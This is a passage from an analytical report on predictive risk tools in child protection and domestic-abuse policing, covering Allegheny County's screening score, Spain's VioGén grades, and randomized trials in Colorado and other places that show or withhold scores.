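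The overall racial gap in investigations doubled, while the gap between similar children shrank slightly, by an amount that could be chance. The most likely reason is that Black children more often have high scores, and a high score now leads to an investigation far more often than before. The critics and the county can therefore both be right about the numbers while disagreeing about whether the scores are fair. If Black children are in more danger, the extra investigations protect them. But if the records reflect years of closer scrutiny of Black families, the tool is causing new investigations because of that past scrutiny. Data on removals can't settle this, because removals may reflect the same scrutiny.

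### Old records and hidden scores

Critics also object to the use of public-service records. Families that rely on public benefits and publicly funded treatment leave more entries in the county's data than families that pay for private help, so the model has more to count against them. The county points out that staff already had access to these records, and had to review them, before the tool was introduced. That addresses the privacy objection, but not the concern that a formula will systematically raise poor families' scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that, among the highest-scoring reports, staff investigated families from poor and richer neighborhoods at about the same rate. This suggests that staff did not add a bias of their own, but it doesn't show whether poor families were too likely to get a high score.

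Stapleton and colleagues held seven discussion groups in 2022 with 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and charity managers. Most of the responses were negative. Participants thought that the tool widened surveillance, repeated old biases and used money that would do more good if given to families. They also wanted affected families to have a say. The county considers the concerns unjustified, partly because the participants had not seen the evidence on racial gaps, but that evidence doesn't address the complaints about money or about families having a say.

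Child Welfare Monitor notes that nobody outside the intake office sees the score, including the families. Keeping it from investigators is sensible, because a high score could bias what they find, but that is no reason to keep it from parents once the investigation is over. The zeros went into real families' scores, and a parent who could see the facts behind her score might have reported the mistake.

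### Children the county did not investigate

The best available figures on missed cases come from Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's second evaluation, which followed children for six months after a report. It covers 31,379 children reported from January 2015 to July 2016, before the tool was introduced, and 20,114 reported from October 2019 to October 2020. Some children appear more than once.

| Per 1,000 reported children | Before the tool | 2019 rules |
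|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 454 | 497 |
| Investigated, then removed within six months | 35 | 34 |
| Screened out, then removed within six months | 13 | 5 |

If we treat removal as the harm, the share of harmed children whom staff had screened out fell from 28% to 12%, while investigations rose by a little over 40 per 1,000 children. The tool probably explains only part of the improvement.

Removals after an investigation stayed level, though they should have risen if the tool had simply moved missed children into the investigated group. Either the investigations led to help that made removal unnecessary, or the county was removing fewer children for other reasons. The county had changed several policies since 2016, and the pandemic began halfway through the second period. Only about a third of the fall in removals among screened-out children came from staff screening out fewer children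 with high scores. The rest came from lower removal rates at every score level, which could reflect better choices by staff or a general decline in removals.

A screened-out child is also unlikely to reach a judge unless somebody makes a new report and staff investigate it. The tool scores the new report too, so a child it ranked too low the first time will probably get another low score, and the default will again be to do nothing. The child then counts as a success in the evaluation. The same problem also affects the finding that fewer screened-out children had a new report that led to services (3.8%, down from 6.5%).

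The county's summary, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), suggests that the tool helped to reduce removals after an investigation. It argues that removals after abuse reports, which the tool does not affect, fell by a smaller and statistically insignificant amount (p = 0.801). But that p-value comes from the unadjusted figures, in which removals after abuse reports rose slightly. In the adjusted figures, removals fell by 33% both after abuse reports and after the reports the tool does affect, which gives no sign that the tool made a difference. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince were more careful, and warned that they could not separate the tool's effects from those of the policies around it.

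The case for the high-risk default is stronger if based on the period before the tool, when no score could have influenced decisions. Staff then screened out 3,399 children who would now have a high-risk label, and a judge removed 7.1% of them from home within six months. To reach each child who was later removed, the county would have had to investigate 13 others in this group, compared with about 270 among screened-out children who would now have a low-risk label. Moving investigators from low-risk to high-risk children would reach far more of those later removed, with no extra staff. These figures may somewhat overstate the difference if the designers also used these reports when they reset the weights in 2019.

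The same evaluation also gives some idea of what happened when staff departed from the defaults.

| Label and decision, 2019 rules | Children | Removed within six months | Reported again within six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk, investigated | 4,185 | 9.3% | 39.6% |
| High-risk, screened out | 928 | 2.8% | 36.4% |
| Low-risk, investigated | 339 | 2.7% | 18.6% |
| Low-risk, screened out | 1,402 | 0.3% | 17.3% |

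Supervisors approved screening out 18% of the children with a high-risk label, compared with about a third under the first version. In both the high-risk and low-risk groups, the children staff screened out were much less likely to be removed from home than those they investigated. This may not reflect good judgment, because an investigation is the usual route to removal. New reports don't depend on an investigation in the same way, and the overridden children had them at nearly the same rate as the rest. Some of the investigated low-risk children in the table were not overrides, because since July 2019 the county has normally investigated any new report about a family with an open case. The figures are therefore compatible with skilled overrides, but also with overrides that were little better than chance.

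Neither evaluation counts injuries or deaths. At the rate in Los Angeles, about one death for every 4,000 reports, two or three of the 10,112 screened-out children would die, too few to compare one set of rules with another. Serious injuries are more common, and the county could find them by matching screened-out children with hospital records. Researchers did this in a randomized trial of a similar tool in Colorado.

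## Domestic abuse killings after a low police risk grade

Spain allows a stricter test of risk grades than Allegheny County does, because its government counts every woman killed by a current or former partner. El Plural's *España sufre 50 mujeres asesinadas por violencia de género* (2026) reports 50 such killings in 2026 by 27 November, two more than in all of 2025. Since 2007, police in most of the country have used a system called VioGén to grade the danger to women who report abuse. Catalonia and the Basque Country have their own systems.

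### From 35 questions to a grade

When police learn that a man has abused his partner, an officer answers 35 questions about the case on a computer. They include whether the violence has got worse in the past six months, whether the man abuses drugs or alcohol, and whether the woman has told him that she wants to leave, according to a 2024 New York Times investigation reprinted in The Star. The designers chose the questions after studying crime statistics, police records and foreign research. The program turns the answers into a grade and gives more weight to some, such as signs that the man is jealous or suicidal.

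The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), issued by the Interior Ministry's security department and in force since mid-2025, sets the current rules for VioGén-2. Police began using this new version in October 2024, according to the Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática (2025). The officer must personally fill in the form, check the woman's account against other sources where possible, and produce a grade before the woman leaves the station. The officer then has up to 72 hours to correct it. The formula doesn't learn from new cases, and its cut-offs stay fixed. That makes it predictable, but the balance of errors can drift as the cases change, as it did with Durham's HART.

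The officer may raise the grade but not lower it, and only because of signs that the form does not cover. Limiting her to those signs is sensible because it prevents her from counting the same sign twice, as American federal probation officers commonly did.

Each grade requires its own protection measures as well as those of the grades below it. The case numbers are for 31 October 2026 and come from *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección* (Elia, 2026).

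| Grade | Active cases | Main protection | Next routine review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 89,541 (83.7%) | Advice, a 24-hour police number, calls or visits | Within 90 days, or 60 if a court order is in force |
| Medium | 16,405 (15.3%) | Occasional patrols at home, work and the children's school; checks that the man obeys court orders | Within 30 days |
| High | 1,026 (1.0%) | Frequent checks on the man's movements; a request to prosecutors for an electronic tag | Within 7 days |
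| Extreme | 20 (0.02%) | Permanent police protection; intensive monitoring of the man | Within 72 hours |

Until 2025 there was a fifth grade, "negligible". Police gave women in it the same help as anyone else reporting a crime and reviewed their cases every three months, according to the Ministerio de Igualdad's *Mujeres víctimas de violencia en la pareja o expareja con atención policial*. The Interior Ministry dropped the grade because its name was misleading, as some of these women later suffered serious assaults. They now count as low risk and get a police contact number and some follow-up, but a woman without a court order may still wait 90 days for a review. The two lowest grades together held 83% of active cases in 2024, almost the same share as the low grade holds now.

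VioGén-2 also gives a case "special relevance" status when the answers match a pattern linked to very serious or lethal violence. The program adds a warning to the file for the judge and recommends an expert assessment. There were 14,037 such cases in October 2026. According to the Ministerio del Interior's *Sistema de seguimiento integral en los casos de Violencia de Género* (2026), the warning appears only in cases graded medium or above, so it can help a woman with a low score only if the same pattern also raises her grade. If all 14,037 cases are still graded above low, the warning covers about four in five cases at those grades, which is too many for a judge to use it to identify the few most urgent.

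### How long a wrong grade lasts

The danger to a woman can change within days, for instance when she leaves or when the man learns of a court date. Under VioGén, officers therefore fill in a second form at each review. The first review must take place within 15 days for cases graded medium or above and for low-risk cases in which a judge has ordered protection. After that, the intervals in the table apply. A new complaint or a breach of a court order triggers an immediate reassessment.

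Police review the lowest-graded cases least often, so they are slowest to correct grades that are wrongly low. Suppose a man becomes much more dangerous 30 days before he attacks, and this change is equally likely to come at any point between two reviews. If reviews are 30 days apart, one is certain to fall within those 30 days. The chance drops to a half if they are 60 days apart and to a third if they are 90 days apart. Police could reassess him sooner, but only if somebody told them that something had changed.

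In January 2025 a woman in Benalmádena reported threats from her former partner and got a medium grade, which at the time meant a review within 30 days. She died in a fire at her home three weeks later, and police arrested the man, according to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*. The shorter first interval in the present rules would have required an officer to review her case before the fire, though nobody can know whether that officer would have raised the grade.

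### A judge who cited the grade

In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman, aged 26, told police near Seville that her husband had punched her in the face and choked her. He had also thrown objects at her, and a kitchen ladle had hit their three-year-old child. Officers interviewed her for about five hours, and VioGén graded her risk as negligible. The next day she went to court with a swollen black eye to ask for a restraining order. The judge refused, citing the grade and the husband's lack of a criminal record. About a month later he stabbed her to death in front of their children. In 2020 her family won a case against the state for failing to assess the danger properly and to protect her.

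A judge should be a second check on the police. Suppose the police miss half of the women in grave danger, and a judge who looks at each case afresh also misses half. If their errors are unrelated, together they miss only a quarter of these women. If the judge simply follows the police grade, they still miss half. In this case, the husband's clean record was hardly independent of the grade, because officers already collect the man's record for their assessment.

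María del Carmen Gutiérrez, a judge in Málaga's gender violence court, told the BBC that the police risk grade is only one of the things she considers. She sometimes grants a protection order to a woman with a low grade and sometimes sees no danger in a case graded high. The criminologist Juan José Medina says nobody has systematically studied how the grades affect court or police decisions. Press reports cover the cases that end in death, so they can't show how often judges protect women whose grade is too low.

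Elia reports that of the 47 women killed in 2026 by 23 November, 13 had previously reported abuse, and eight of those 13 had a restraining order in force.

### 55 of 98

Between 2007 and 2024, current or former partners killed 990 women in Spain. Police had assessed 247 of them with VioGén. The other 743 had never come to police attention, so a better formula could not have helped them. The ministry refused to disclose the grades of the 247, so The New York Times used reports that a judicial agency had published almost every year from 2010 to 2022. These gave the grades of 98 women who were later killed, 55 of whom (56%) had been graded negligible or low.

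Whether that shows the tool doesn't work depends on how many of the surviving women had the same grades. If the low grades made up 83% of cases, as in 2024, they accounted for a smaller share of killings than of cases. The table applies these shares to 100,000 women and an invented total of 100 killings, which is far above the real rate.

| Grade | Women | Killed | Killed per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
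| Negligible or low | 83,000 | 56 | 6.7 |
| Medium, high or extreme | 17,000 | 44 | 26 |

The rate of killings in the low group is about a quarter of the rate in the rest, but most of the killings are still in the low group because it is five times as large.

Better ranking helps less than one might expect. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, the Spanish figures imply an AUC of about 0.71, close to what independent studies found for the VRAG and the HCR-20. The next table keeps each grade the same size as now and changes only the AUC.

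| AUC | Killings among the 83% graded lowest | Killings among the 1% graded highest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 58% | 6% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 8% |
| 0.80 | 41% | 13% |
| 0.90 | 20% | 30% |

Even if a tool had an AUC of 0.90, far better than any in common use for predicting violence, one killing in five would follow a low grade. The women given the strongest protection would account for fewer than a third of the deaths.

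### How far to trust the comparison

The 83% share of cases with the two lowest grades is from 2024, but the killings are from 2010 to 2022. If only 70% of cases had those grades in the earlier years, their rate of killings would have been a little over half that of the rest. If the share was 56%, the two groups would have had the same rate. There were also only 98 deaths, so the true share of killings after a low grade could be anywhere between about 46% and 66%. Even if the 83% share applied throughout, the rate in the low group could be anywhere from a sixth to two fifths of the rate in the rest.

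The 83% is also based on the grades women held on one day, after any reviews. Police in Málaga told the BBC that they grade nine or ten women a month as being at extreme risk, but on 31 May 2026 the ministry counted only one such woman in the province. Evidently most women hold that grade for only a few days. The share of women who start with a low grade is therefore probably below 83%. If the judicial reports give first grades, the calculation overstates the tool's performance.

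Police protection can also make the grading look worse than it is. Suppose it prevents half of the killings among women graded medium or above. Without it, there would have been 88 killings in that group instead of 44, and the rate in the low group would be about an eighth of the rate in the rest. Women graded low would then account for 39% of all killings, not 56%. Better protection for women graded medium or above raises the low group's share of deaths, so a rise in that share doesn't by itself show that the grading has got worse.

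The ministry objects that some of the killings took place more than a year after the first assessment, and that in others the killer was a different partner. The second objection is fair, because a grade for one man does not measure the risk from another. The first is weaker, because officers may close a low-risk case if no court order is in force and they have contacted the woman at least once and reassessed the risk. If the man kills her a year later, her death is relevant to whether they should have closed the case.

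Deaths can also reveal errors that don't show up in other records. Designers usually check a tool like VioGén against new complaints, and women born abroad make fewer of them. Martinez, Garcia and colleagues asked whether these women suffer less repeated violence or just go back to the police less often. For 2015 to 2021, they found five times as many killings after an earlier report among women born abroad as among women born in Spain. A formula fitted to complaints would therefore give foreign-born women grades that are too low. They propose the separate scale for lethal violence as a remedy.

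As evidence for VioGén, the ministry cites a fall in repeat attacks from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007. This is weak evidence, because the share would also fall if more women now report less severe abuse, or if fewer return to the police after a second attack. Eticas, an organization that studies the social effects of technology, offered in 2018 to audit the system confidentially and for free, but the ministry did not approve the proposal. Juan José López-Ossorio, the ministry's head of research on gender violence, fears that an outside audit could endanger the women on file. That concern justifies protecting their records, but not withholding a yearly table of first grades, last grades and killings, which would settle most of the doubts above without identifying anyone.

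Such a table should also include the grades that officers changed. Officials told the New York Times that officers accept the computed grade about 95% of the time, a figure that the BBC traces to a 2014 study. That figure doesn't show whether officers agree with the grade or defer to it, a tendency called automation bias. Recording each officer's own grade before showing them the computed one would distinguish the two. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences decisions, recommends that order.

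### What stronger protection for the low group would take

If police reviewed every low-risk case every 30 days, as they do at medium risk, they would carry out at least 540,000 more reviews a year. At this year's pace, about 14 women who had already reported abuse will be killed in 2026. If 56% of them had a low grade, that is about eight of the almost 90,000 women graded low risk, or one in 11,000. That would mean more than 60,000 extra reviews for each of these deaths, and the reviews would prevent only some of them.

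Preventing killings would hardly justify more frequent contact on its own, but most of the benefit would come from preventing other assaults. In the Interior Ministry's figures, 8% of women graded negligible and 14% of those graded low reported further harm. At those rates, between 7,000 and 12,500 of the women now graded low would report it. An agency that counts only deaths will therefore set its threshold too high.

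Staff time limits the protection police can provide. A police union told the New York Times that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 women. The rules require officers to tell their superiors, and record in VioGén, when they can't provide the protection a grade requires. Those records could show how often women graded medium or high risk don't get that protection.

### England and Wales: a questionnaire and an officer's judgment

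Police in England and Wales have long graded domestic abuse risk without a formula. Many forces use DASH, the Domestic Abuse, Stalking, Harassment and Honour-based Violence Assessment, in which an officer asks a fixed list of questions and then decides whether the risk is standard, medium or high. Some forces instead use a checklist called DARA. This approach resembles structured professional judgment in form, although an officer at someone's front door has far less time and training than a psychiatrist using the HCR-20.

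These officers did worse than the base rate alone in the 2020 comparison by Grogger, Ivandic and Kirchmaier, but successful protection could have hidden their skill. Suppose that 20 of 100 women whom officers graded high would have suffered another serious attack, and that the police prevented 12 of these. The records would then show attacks on 8% of the women graded high. If 10% of the other women were attacked, the officers would seem to have graded the safer women as high risk, although the women they graded high had faced twice the danger before the police stepped in.

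*Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier, 2026) develops methods to correct for the abuse that police prevent. Even after this correction, officers predicted serious repeat abuse poorly, in some cases worse than chance. Successful protection therefore doesn't explain the earlier result, unless the correction badly underestimates how much abuse the police prevent.

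The 2026 study also found signs of representativeness bias in how officers reach their grades, which means judging a case by how closely it resembles a typical dangerous one and neglecting how often such cases end badly. Officers also seemed to overreact to some information, sort cases into broad types and attend to only some of the facts. Using information from outside the questionnaire improved the predictions of more skilled officers but worsened those of less skilled officers.

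Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found the same split among bail judges, so it is probably not limited to the police or to DASH. It complicates Spain's rule that officers may raise a grade only because of facts outside the form, since the rule gives the same freedom to officers who use those facts well and to those who use them badly.

Nobody has tested the Spanish formula and the English officers on the same cases. The available evidence favours using a formula to set the first grade, since the random forest in the 2020 comparison did better than the officers with the same questionnaire. But that evidence is about repeat abuse in general, not killings. A formula of ordinary quality in England that flagged one case in six would probably also miss about half of the killings.

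### A Basque scale that graded severe cases low

Police in the Basque Country have used their own tool, the EPV, since 2009. It has 20 items, and officers send the score to the judge with their report. In *Judging the algorithm* (2022), Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García Marcos examined how psychologists had built the tool. One of the three is a judge in the Basque courts.

The psychologists started with 1,081 men whose partners had reported them. Police classed 269 as severe cases, meaning they had tried to kill their partner or had seriously injured her, and the other 812 as less severe. Officers answered 58 questions about each man, and the psychologists kept the 20 that best separated the two groups. More than half of the severe cases still got a low grade.

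A lower cut-off would reduce that share but would not fix the study's design, which compared men who had already committed severe violence with men who had not and followed neither group afterwards. An item can be common among men who have just tried to kill someone even if it would not have identified them beforehand. The police who sorted the men into groups also knew the answers to the questions, which probably made the items look better than they are. The Basque figure is therefore not comparable with Spain's 56%, which concerns women killed after their assessment.

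Valdivia and her co-authors also describe María (a pseudonym), who reported her former husband in 2018. The EPV graded her risk as low. He had made no death threats, but he was stalking her and their daughter, walking around their home and ringing the entryphone. The EPV had no item for this behavior. The judge read the full report and concluded that the risk was high.

This second check failed Escarraman but worked here because the judge had the facts as well as the score. Basque judges know little about how the designers built the tool, and some have only an hour to decide what protection to order.

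## Field trials that gave or withheld a risk score at random

Allegheny County gave its score to all its screeners at once, so the evaluators had to compare years that also differed in policy. A randomized trial avoids this problem by using a lottery to decide which cases come with a score. The same staff handle both kinds of case in the same weeks, so any later difference between the two groups comes from either the score or chance. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, ran such a trial with 4,681 children and tracked them through hospital records, which can show harm that the child protection agency never noticed.

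### A lottery by household

The trial took place in one of Colorado's largest counties, from November 2020 to March 2022. Three or four teams of about five social workers met every weekday morning to go through new reports. Each team heard what the caller had said, looked up the family's history and talked until everyone agreed whether to send an investigator. They sent one in about 30% of cases.

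The group that designed Allegheny's score built a similar one for this county. It predicts whether a judge will remove the child from home within two years, mostly from the family's past dealings with child protection, and has an AUC of 0.76. The chance of removal is less than 0.5% for a child with a score of 1, 14% for a child with a 15, and 48% for a child with a 20. The score doesn't use the current allegation, and workers could already look up nearly all the facts behind it. Managers encouraged teams to check the score after hearing the allegation but didn't require it, and no score triggered a default decision. Teams wrote the score down for at least 73% of the children who had one.

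The software randomly assigned each household to one of the two groups at its first report during the trial. The screen showed no score for control families. Families stayed in the same group if they were reported again. Because 42% of the children had another report during the trial, a new random assignment each time would have given many control families a score.

Coding errors by the tool's designers, who ran the software, overwrote some of the random assignments and later gave some larger groups of siblings a better chance of getting the score. Grimon and Mills dropped the 238 children whose original group was lost and adjusted for family size in the other cases. In all, they left out about a third of the randomized children, mostly for other reasons, such as having a sibling already in the trial. The children who remained in the two groups were similar on the characteristics measured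 beforehand, including earlier hospital visits. Grimon and Mills did not build the tool, but their study belongs to a research program that the tool's designers lead.

### Harm measured in hospitals

The agency's own records were a poor way to judge the score, because removals depend on staff decisions and new reports depend on whether someone calls. Doctors diagnose maltreatment independently of the agency, but such diagnoses are rare and most cases go undiagnosed. Grimon and Mills therefore counted six kinds of hospital visit that earlier research had linked to abuse or neglect. They started counting 30 days after the report, because an investigator may send a child to a doctor for an old problem.

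| Kind of hospital visit | Visits per child, control group | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 0.543 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Preventable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Drug or alcohol exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.59 |

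The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect. All six changes are in the same direction, but they are not independent, because one visit can count under several headings.

The fall in injuries meant about one fewer admission for every 30 children. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the standard error, runs from 43% fewer injuries to 2% more. The result is promising, but the true effect could be small or zero.

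Grimon and Mills combined the six outcomes into a harm index by expressing each in standard deviations, a measure of how widely children differ, and averaging them, so rare kinds of visit count as much as common ones. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams could see the score, with a 95% interval from almost zero to 0.10 (p = 0.046). For comparison, the index was 0.46 higher for children whom the county removed from home than for the rest. The researchers had listed the six outcomes in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans before a trial, but had not specified how to combine them. Other ways of combining them gave similar results, with p-values up to 0.10.

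The largest effect was among the children with the most harm. In the control group, 1.5% of children were among the 1% of the whole sample with the most harm, compared with about 0.6% of children whose teams had the score. That is roughly 30 children compared with 16, although the control group was smaller. Most children with a hospital diagnosis of maltreatment were in this worst 1%, so this finding is the closest to the cases an agency most fears missing. The difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.004), but the researchers had not planned this comparison, and it rests on fewer than 50 children.

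Two checks make the results more believable. The share of children with any hospital visit hardly changed, so families had not just stopped seeking care. When teams looked for a score that was temporarily unavailable, the children did about as well as the control group. But the estimates have changed between versions of the study. An abstract in the American Economic Association's *Decision-Making in Child Protective Services* (2024) put the fall in injuries at 32%.

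Almost none of this appears in the agency's own records. Removals and new reports did not clearly change, and the trial had only about a 20% chance of detecting a 15% change in removals. An evaluator without the hospital data would probably have concluded that the score had no effect.

### Different children at the same score

Teams with the score did not investigate more families than teams without it, and both investigated high-scoring children at about the same rate as low-scoring children. This may be partly because state law requires an investigation of some allegations and rules it out for others, whatever the family's history. Also, 30% of the children with the highest score had already been investigated in the previous year.

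Having the score changed which children the teams chose to investigate among those with similar scores. The clearest evidence comes from the children they did not investigate, whose harm index was 0.06 lower when the team had the score, although this could be chance (p about 0.07). The lottery had made the children whose teams had the score and those whose teams did not equally endangered at the start. Since nobody investigated these remaining children, less harm among them means that the team had picked out more of the endangered ones. Investigators, who did not normally see the score, also found existing injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had the score, up from 6% when it did not.

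Grimon and Mills think the score summed up a long file, which left the team free to think about the new allegation. The discussion notes support this idea only weakly. Teams with a score mentioned siblings or custody in 63% of cases, compared with 59% for teams without one, and used words about time, such as "new" or "prior", in 69% compared with 65%. When the researchers used the topics in the notes to predict which teams had seen a score, the AUC was 0.55, barely better than guessing. The stronger evidence is that almost all of the benefit went to harder cases, such as the half in which the notes recorded some uncertainty. The researchers can't rule out that any number on the screen would have helped by reminding teams to consider the family's history.

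### Risk or benefit?

Grimon and Mills also suggest that teams considered how much a visit would help, as well as how much danger the child was in. The threshold c/(eL) depends on e, the share of harm that a response prevents, so a visit may be more worthwhile for a child at moderate risk whom it could protect than for a child at high risk whom three visits have failed to help. A score that predicts removal is only a rough measure of danger and does not measure e.

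The trial did not measure e for any child, and most of the evidence about the teams' choices concerns danger. The size of the effect gives a hint, though. The teams closed the reports on 70% of children, and with the score these children had 0.06 less harm. The 30% they investigated must then have been in more danger than their counterparts in the control group, by 0.06 × 70/30, or 0.14. If every investigation prevents the same share e of the harm, choosing more endangered children lowers average harm by

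0.7 × 0.06 − 0.3 × 0.14 × (1 − e) = 0.042e.

Investigations that prevented all harm would account for only 0.042 of the 0.050 reduction, and those that prevented half would account for 0.021. Grimon and Mills say that better choices could explain the whole reduction, but that would require investigations to be almost perfectly effective. Otherwise, the teams with a score must also have chosen children whom a visit could help more, or the estimates are somewhat too high by chance. The intervals are wide enough that chance is an adequate explanation.

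### If the algorithm had decided alone

State law did not allow the algorithm to decide cases alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated the result of doing so from the control group. They ranked the control children by score and assumed that the algorithm would select the top 30% for investigation, the same share that the teams investigated. Each child was therefore selected by both the algorithm and the team, by the algorithm only, by the team only, or by neither.

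| | Algorithm would investigate | Algorithm would close |
|---|---|---|
| Team investigated | Use the recorded harm | Assume the child would have been no worse off without the visit |
| Team closed the report | Subtract an assumed benefit from the recorded harm | Use the recorded harm |

The assumption in the top right cell favors the algorithm, because some of those visits must have helped. For the bottom left cell, the researchers tried a wide range of benefits from a visit. When they assumed a visit lowered the index by less than one standard deviation, which is about twice the gap between removed children and the rest, there was less harm under teams with a score than under the algorithm alone. But the difference was never statistically clear.

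So the trial gives some support to the view that discretion with a score beats automation, but less than the abstract's claim that it "would outperform" suggests. The exercise also can't show whether teams without a score beat the algorithm, because its assumptions guarantee that the algorithm looks at least as good. The algorithm was also at a disadvantage because it had no information about the allegation and predicted removal, while the researchers counted hospital visits. A program trained on injuries and given the caller's account might do better.

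That handicap may explain why these social workers did so much better than the bail judges in Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study, 90% of whom did worse than the algorithm. The judges were compared with a score on the outcomes it was built to predict, whereas the Colorado teams knew the most important fact in the case, which their score did not include.

### If top scores had forced an investigation

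In a second exercise, Grimon and Mills considered whether the county should have investigated every child with a very high score, roughly as Allegheny County does by default. They looked at children with a score of 20 whom the teams had not investigated. In the control group, these children's harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so requiring investigations might have reached many children in danger. When teams had the score, the figure was only 0.1 above average, which suggests that although they still closed many reports with a score of 20, they mostly chose the right ones to close.

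If this is correct, a mandate would mainly help teams that don't look at the score. But the difference between the two groups could be chance (p = 0.07), and each group probably had only about a hundred such children. The comparison also assumes that the harm that still occurred among these children is a good guide to how much harm a visit would prevent. If the number of investigations is fixed, a mandate would also displace other visits.

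### Black, Hispanic and low-income children

In the control group, Hispanic children and children whose families received food stamps had a higher harm index than other children. When teams had the score, the gap was 82% smaller for Hispanic children and 55% smaller for children whose families received food stamps, but neither change was statistically significant (p = 0.16 and 0.17). The gap for Black children was 62% smaller, but the trial included only 170 Black children, so this estimate is very imprecise (p = 0.55).

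The findings on investigations are a little firmer. When teams could not see the score, they investigated about half of Black children and 30% of the others, after adjusting for differences in score. When they could see it, the gap was 13 percentage points smaller, a difference that could be due to chance. Nearly all of the reduction came from Black children with below-average scores, for whom the gap fell from 43 points to about 2. That fall was statistically significant, but some subgroups had as few as 23 children, and the preregistered analysis found a smaller effect that could be due to chance. The trial found no sign that these children came to more harm as a result, though it could have missed a moderate increase.

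Teams investigated Hispanic and low-income children about as often as others, but relying on the algorithm alone would have led to significantly more investigations of these children. Grimon and Mills count this in favor of human judgment, since the extra investigations did not seem to reduce harm further. That conclusion depends on the assumptions behind the algorithm-only exercise, and these children did have more harm to prevent.

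### Trials in other child protection agencies

The Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid* describes a similar tool in another Colorado county, which ran a year-long trial from February 2019. Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman evaluated it. The county randomly chose which teams would see the score each day rather than assigning families to groups, so a family that came back could change groups, which blurred the difference between them. The pandemic then disrupted the trial. Grimon and Mills report that discussions became slightly shorter and investigation rates changed somewhat, but that the trial lacked the statistical power to detect effects on children. Teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports and no less likely to close low-risk ones.

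The transcripts that Wildeman and his co-authors analyzed come from this trial. They cover 207 reports, only some of which had a score. The score changed the decision in two, both times towards a stronger response. In one, a score of 16 led a worker to ask colleagues to reconsider unexplained cuts. In the other, the child scored 20 and already had an open report, and the team asked the workers handling it to look into a new allegation of sexual abuse.

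In Douglas County, teams formed a first view before looking at the score, and they mostly explained away any disagreement between the two. In the larger county, teams looked at the score before deliberating. If this order matters, asking workers to record their own grade first may lead them to pay less attention to the score. Nobody has yet randomized the order in child protection, and the two counties also differed in training and trial design.

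Staff did respond to high scores in a newer trial. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports on 4,752 child referrals randomized over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Supervisors who saw a score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, while little changed for lower-risk children. Later maltreatment reports fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial gaps widened. Baron describes the score in StateScoop's *Why don’t more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* as a nudge to pay attention to a family, not an instruction to remove the child.

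These results are weaker evidence of reduced harm than the Colorado results. A child in foster care has left the home that callers were worried about, so the extra placements could directly account for part of the fall in reports. Hospital records would help show whether harm also fell.

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) used a natural experiment instead of random assignment. In a large western county, a technical limit meant that teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Across about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, access to the score led teams to investigate fewer low-risk reports and to choose the milder kind of investigation more often. It made no difference to higher-risk reports, and the effects faded with time. For an agency worried about misses, this is the least encouraging result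 of the four, from the study with the most cases. However, the study measured staff decisions, and the Colorado trial found that children's health improved even though the investigation rate at each score barely changed.

### One judge in Wisconsin

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial with one bail judge in Dane County, Wisconsin. The Public Safety Assessment rates an arrested person from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and again on the risk of a new offence, and adds a yes-or-no warning about new violence. A court employee numbered the cases in order of arrival, and the number determined whether the judge saw these scores, so the assignment was in effect random. The judge could ignore the scores. Across 1,891 cases, they had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what the arrested people did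 next.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) uses the same trial to test whether the score improved the judge's decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang had to estimate what detained people would have done if released, but random assignment makes that unnecessary. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and the judge releases 700 without the score, of whom 100 offend, and 720 with it, of whom 105 offend. With the score, misses rise by 5 and the number of harmless people released rises from 600 to 615. Both groups contain the same number of harmless people, apart from chance, so the judge detained 15 fewer of them with the score. The score is then worth having if a miss is less than three times as bad as a false alarm. An agency can do this calculation without knowing how many harmless people it detains.

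In the real data, the score did not improve the judge's decisions about cash bail, and following the algorithm alone generally did worse than the judge. This agrees with the Colorado estimate that staff add something to a score, but the data cover only one judge. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County records to simulate judges who respond differently to a score, and the estimated effect changes with the choice of judges and the design of the experiment.

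A further trial, in four Utah counties, is closer to how police grade a case. *Triage Score* (2026) explains that a Utah judge first decides on release without a hearing, after reading the charges, the police statement and perhaps the person's record online. Random assignment determines whether the file also includes the risk assessment. Because the researchers can see everything the judge saw, they can more plausibly compare similar people whom judges treated differently. They need that comparison to estimate how a decision changes what a person does, and so to move from scoring risk towards scoring the benefit of a response.

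### Too few deaths to count

An estimated 1,750 children died from abuse and neglect in the United States in 2020, according to the American Economic Association session. About seven million children are reported each year, so there is at most about one death for every 4,000 reported children, similar to the rate in Los Angeles. At that rate, the Colorado trial would have included about one death.

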